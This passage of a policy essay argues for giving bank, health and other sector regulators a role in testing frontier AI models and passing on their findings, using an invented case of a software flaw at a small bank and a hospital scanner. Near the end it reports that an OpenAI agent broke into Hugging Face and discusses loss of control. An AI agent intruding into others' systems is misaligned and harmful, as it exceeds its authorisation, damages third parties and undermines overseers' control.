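Governments could avoid two problems by coordinating their tests of AI models. If six governments each tested a model separately, they would repeat much of the work and might delay a useful tool. If only the developer's home government tested it, the others would have to rely on whatever that government chose to share. AISI and CAISI have already shown that joint tests are possible by testing the Chinese model Kimi K3 together.

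Sector regulators could make these tests more realistic. AISI's simulated company network can show whether a model can take over office computers, but not whether it could stop a hospital's infusion pumps or change the balances in a bank's main database. A health regulator could tell the testers which devices are common and hard to patch. A bank supervisor could supply a simplified copy of a typical small bank's systems, including its outside suppliers. If the testers reported that a model had broken into this copy in, say, four of ten attempts, a supervisor could act on that much more easily than on a score from general exercises.

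Neither Bailey nor any other financial regulator can make a developer wait, which is an obvious weakness in his proposal. The executive order lets developers give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. That is enough time for a set of tests, but developers can decline, and the order does not provide for sharing the results with foreign supervisors. The planned benchmark is also classified, so even US bank examiners may not see the details.

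The order lets the government help developers choose the trusted partners. It names no bank, telecom, energy or health regulator in this process, although other agencies may take part where appropriate. Sector regulators' advice could be valuable because a developer choosing alone might pick another large bank that can already afford good security, while a bank regulator might suggest the company that runs the core software for several hundred small banks.

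The ESRB has focused on Europe's access to models. Its July report and the accompanying warning contain several ideas, though the report doesn't list its policy options. EU countries would get timely access to new models, with advice from the authorities that know each part of the financial sector. Access would not be limited to a few countries or types of institution. Existing industry groups could use the models on behalf of smaller firms, and financial authorities would include cooperation between sectors in the attack simulations they already run. The ESRB also thought enforcing the AI Act could address some of its concerns.

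Shared testing for smaller firms is the most practical of these ideas. If 300 banks use the same program, one team could examine it and send them all the results, instead of 300 teams mostly repeating each other's work. Wider access is harder to judge, because it would help more defenders but also make leaks more likely. The EU also cannot guarantee access through its own laws while the US government can restrict exports. *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns* (Roux, 2026) reports that the ESRB wants the EU to build up its own capacity and expertise, which would take longer but would reduce its dependence on the US.

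### From a laboratory finding to a hospital scanner

A made-up case shows where these arrangements would help. In early 2027, an American developer finds that its unreleased model can exploit an unknown flaw in a program that technicians use to repair computers remotely. A small bank in Ohio runs the program on its office computers. The program is also built into a scanner at a rural hospital, but nobody at the hospital knows it is there.

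| Day | Who acts | What should happen | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Reports the flaw and offers the government access to the model | It waits, because both steps are voluntary |
| 3 | NSA | Tests the model and warns other agencies | Bank and health officials never see the classified result |
| 5 | CERT Coordination Center | Confirms the flaw and contacts the program's maker | The report waits for an analyst |
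| 20 | Program's maker | Finishes a patch | It has too few engineers |
| 25 | Program's maker and CISA | Publish the patch and warn users | The warning does not list products that contain the program |
| 26 | Bank's technology supplier | Installs the patch overnight | The contract does not cover night work |
| 27 | Hospital | Moves the scanner to a separate part of its network | Staff do not know that the scanner is affected |
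| 90 | Scanner's manufacturer | Finishes testing and sends the hospital an update | The scanner is too old for updates |

A delay before Day 25 is dangerous mainly if someone else finds the flaw. After that, attackers can work it out from the patch. The most dangerous delays are therefore likely to be those at the end of the process, in the bank and the hospital, where AISI and CAISI have no authority.

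A regulator could make a real difference for the bank. Many small banks buy their technology from the same few suppliers, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve can examine some of these companies. The agencies could call one supplier instead of writing to hundreds of banks on Day 25. They could ask when it would install the patch for all its customers, and ask for confirmation the next day.

In the EU, supervisors could search banks' contract registers for the program's maker. But the ESRB warns that the registers may miss software deeper in the supply chain, and some firms do not have to keep a register. The search might therefore miss the program if it were part of another company's product.

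The hospital is in a worse position. The US health agency ASPR can publish advice but cannot make a hospital isolate a scanner. The FDA could press the manufacturer to say which models contain the program, and Health-ISAC could pass the list on to hospitals. If the list reached the hospital on Day 40, the scanner would have been exposed for 15 days after the patch came out. If the hospital heard nothing before the manufacturer's update on Day 90, the scanner would have been exposed for 65 days.

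The executive order offers both organisations some help by directing CISA to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. But the hospital first needs a list of the software inside its devices and someone with time to use the tools. In this case, a short message naming the scanner would probably help more than access to a powerful model.

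### Objections to a larger role

Involving sector regulators more could create more paperwork. Between 7 July and the end of August 2026, a large euro-area bank could read a letter from the ECB, a warning from the ESRB, a joint statement from three EU authorities and a letter from the Financial Stability Board. The bank would also have had to decide whether to join one of the new private schemes for handling software flaws. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had each started one by August.

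Most of these documents ask for the same basic measures, so there is less duplication than their number suggests. According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026), the three EU authorities built on the ECB's letter and the ESRB's warning to encourage a consistent approach. Regulators could go further by accepting the same evidence. For instance, if the ECB already has a bank's action plan, another authority could read that plan instead of asking for a new one.

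Another weakness is that the earliest warnings depend on developers' goodwill. A sector regulator cannot pass on a finding that a developer keeps to itself, and developers have reasons to stay silent, such as protecting a product launch. Australia's government did not hear about the June Medicare breach until September. Independent testing only reduces the problem, because AISI and CAISI need the developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

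A legal duty for developers to report would be a better solution than closer relations with them. It could apply when a model passes an agreed level of hacking skill or an AI agent breaks into someone else's system. The EU AI Office is better placed than a bank regulator to receive these reports because it already has power over developers. It would then need a list of contacts at the sector regulators and a deadline for telling them. Sector regulators would still depend on a single report from the developer.

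Sector regulators also have little to offer against some of the gravest dangers. If a model helped someone design a deadly virus, faster patching would not help. The developer could train the model to refuse, and companies that sell made-to-order DNA could check customers' orders, but bank, telecom and energy regulators oversee neither kind of company. Health authorities might detect the outbreak and would treat the victims, but they would be too late to prevent it.

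Loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people cannot stop or correct, is not specific to any industry either. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agent broke into in July, is not a bank, phone carrier, power company or hospital. Crisanto and colleagues report that after the break-in, OpenAI suggested combining tests before release with gradual deployment, close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a release. Those are tasks for a developer, and sector regulators mostly lack the knowledge to check that they are done.

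This is a good reason to keep institutions that specialise in AI, but not a reason to avoid using sector regulators for the risks they understand. The danger is that governments will judge progress by the most visible activity. Bank supervisors can publish letters, plans and repair times, while a body that studies biological misuse may have little to show in a year when nothing goes wrong. Moving money from that body to bank supervisors would improve protection against hackers but weaken protection against a pandemic.

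Regulators also differ in capacity. The ECB can analyse action plans from all the large banks it supervises, but many health and energy regulators have far fewer specialists, and the Federal Reserve plans to cut its supervision staff. The ESRB warns that weaker firms can endanger the whole financial system, and a weak regulator can increase this risk by leaving those firms without help. A national body such as AISI could test models for all regulators, which would be less wasteful than having each one hire its own AI testers. Each regulator would then need only a few people to apply the results to its own industry.

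Finally, frequent warnings may lead firms to ignore them. Suppose a small bank's only security employee receives 40 warnings a month and needs half an hour to check whether each one affects the bank, which takes 20 hours in total. If only two concern software the bank runs, a supplier or supervisor who knew this could reduce the work to one hour. Acting CISA director Nick Andersen made a similar point in August when he called for "ruthless prioritization", according to Wiley Rein's alert.

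Regulators could set a threshold for urgent warnings, much as Shah proposed for emergency meetings, and send routine news separately. An urgent warning would list the affected products and one or two actions for firms to take, with a deadline. For the most serious cases, regulators could require a short reply, as NERC did in its alert about data centres. If most firms replied that they did not use the product, the regulator would know to send its next warning to fewer firms.
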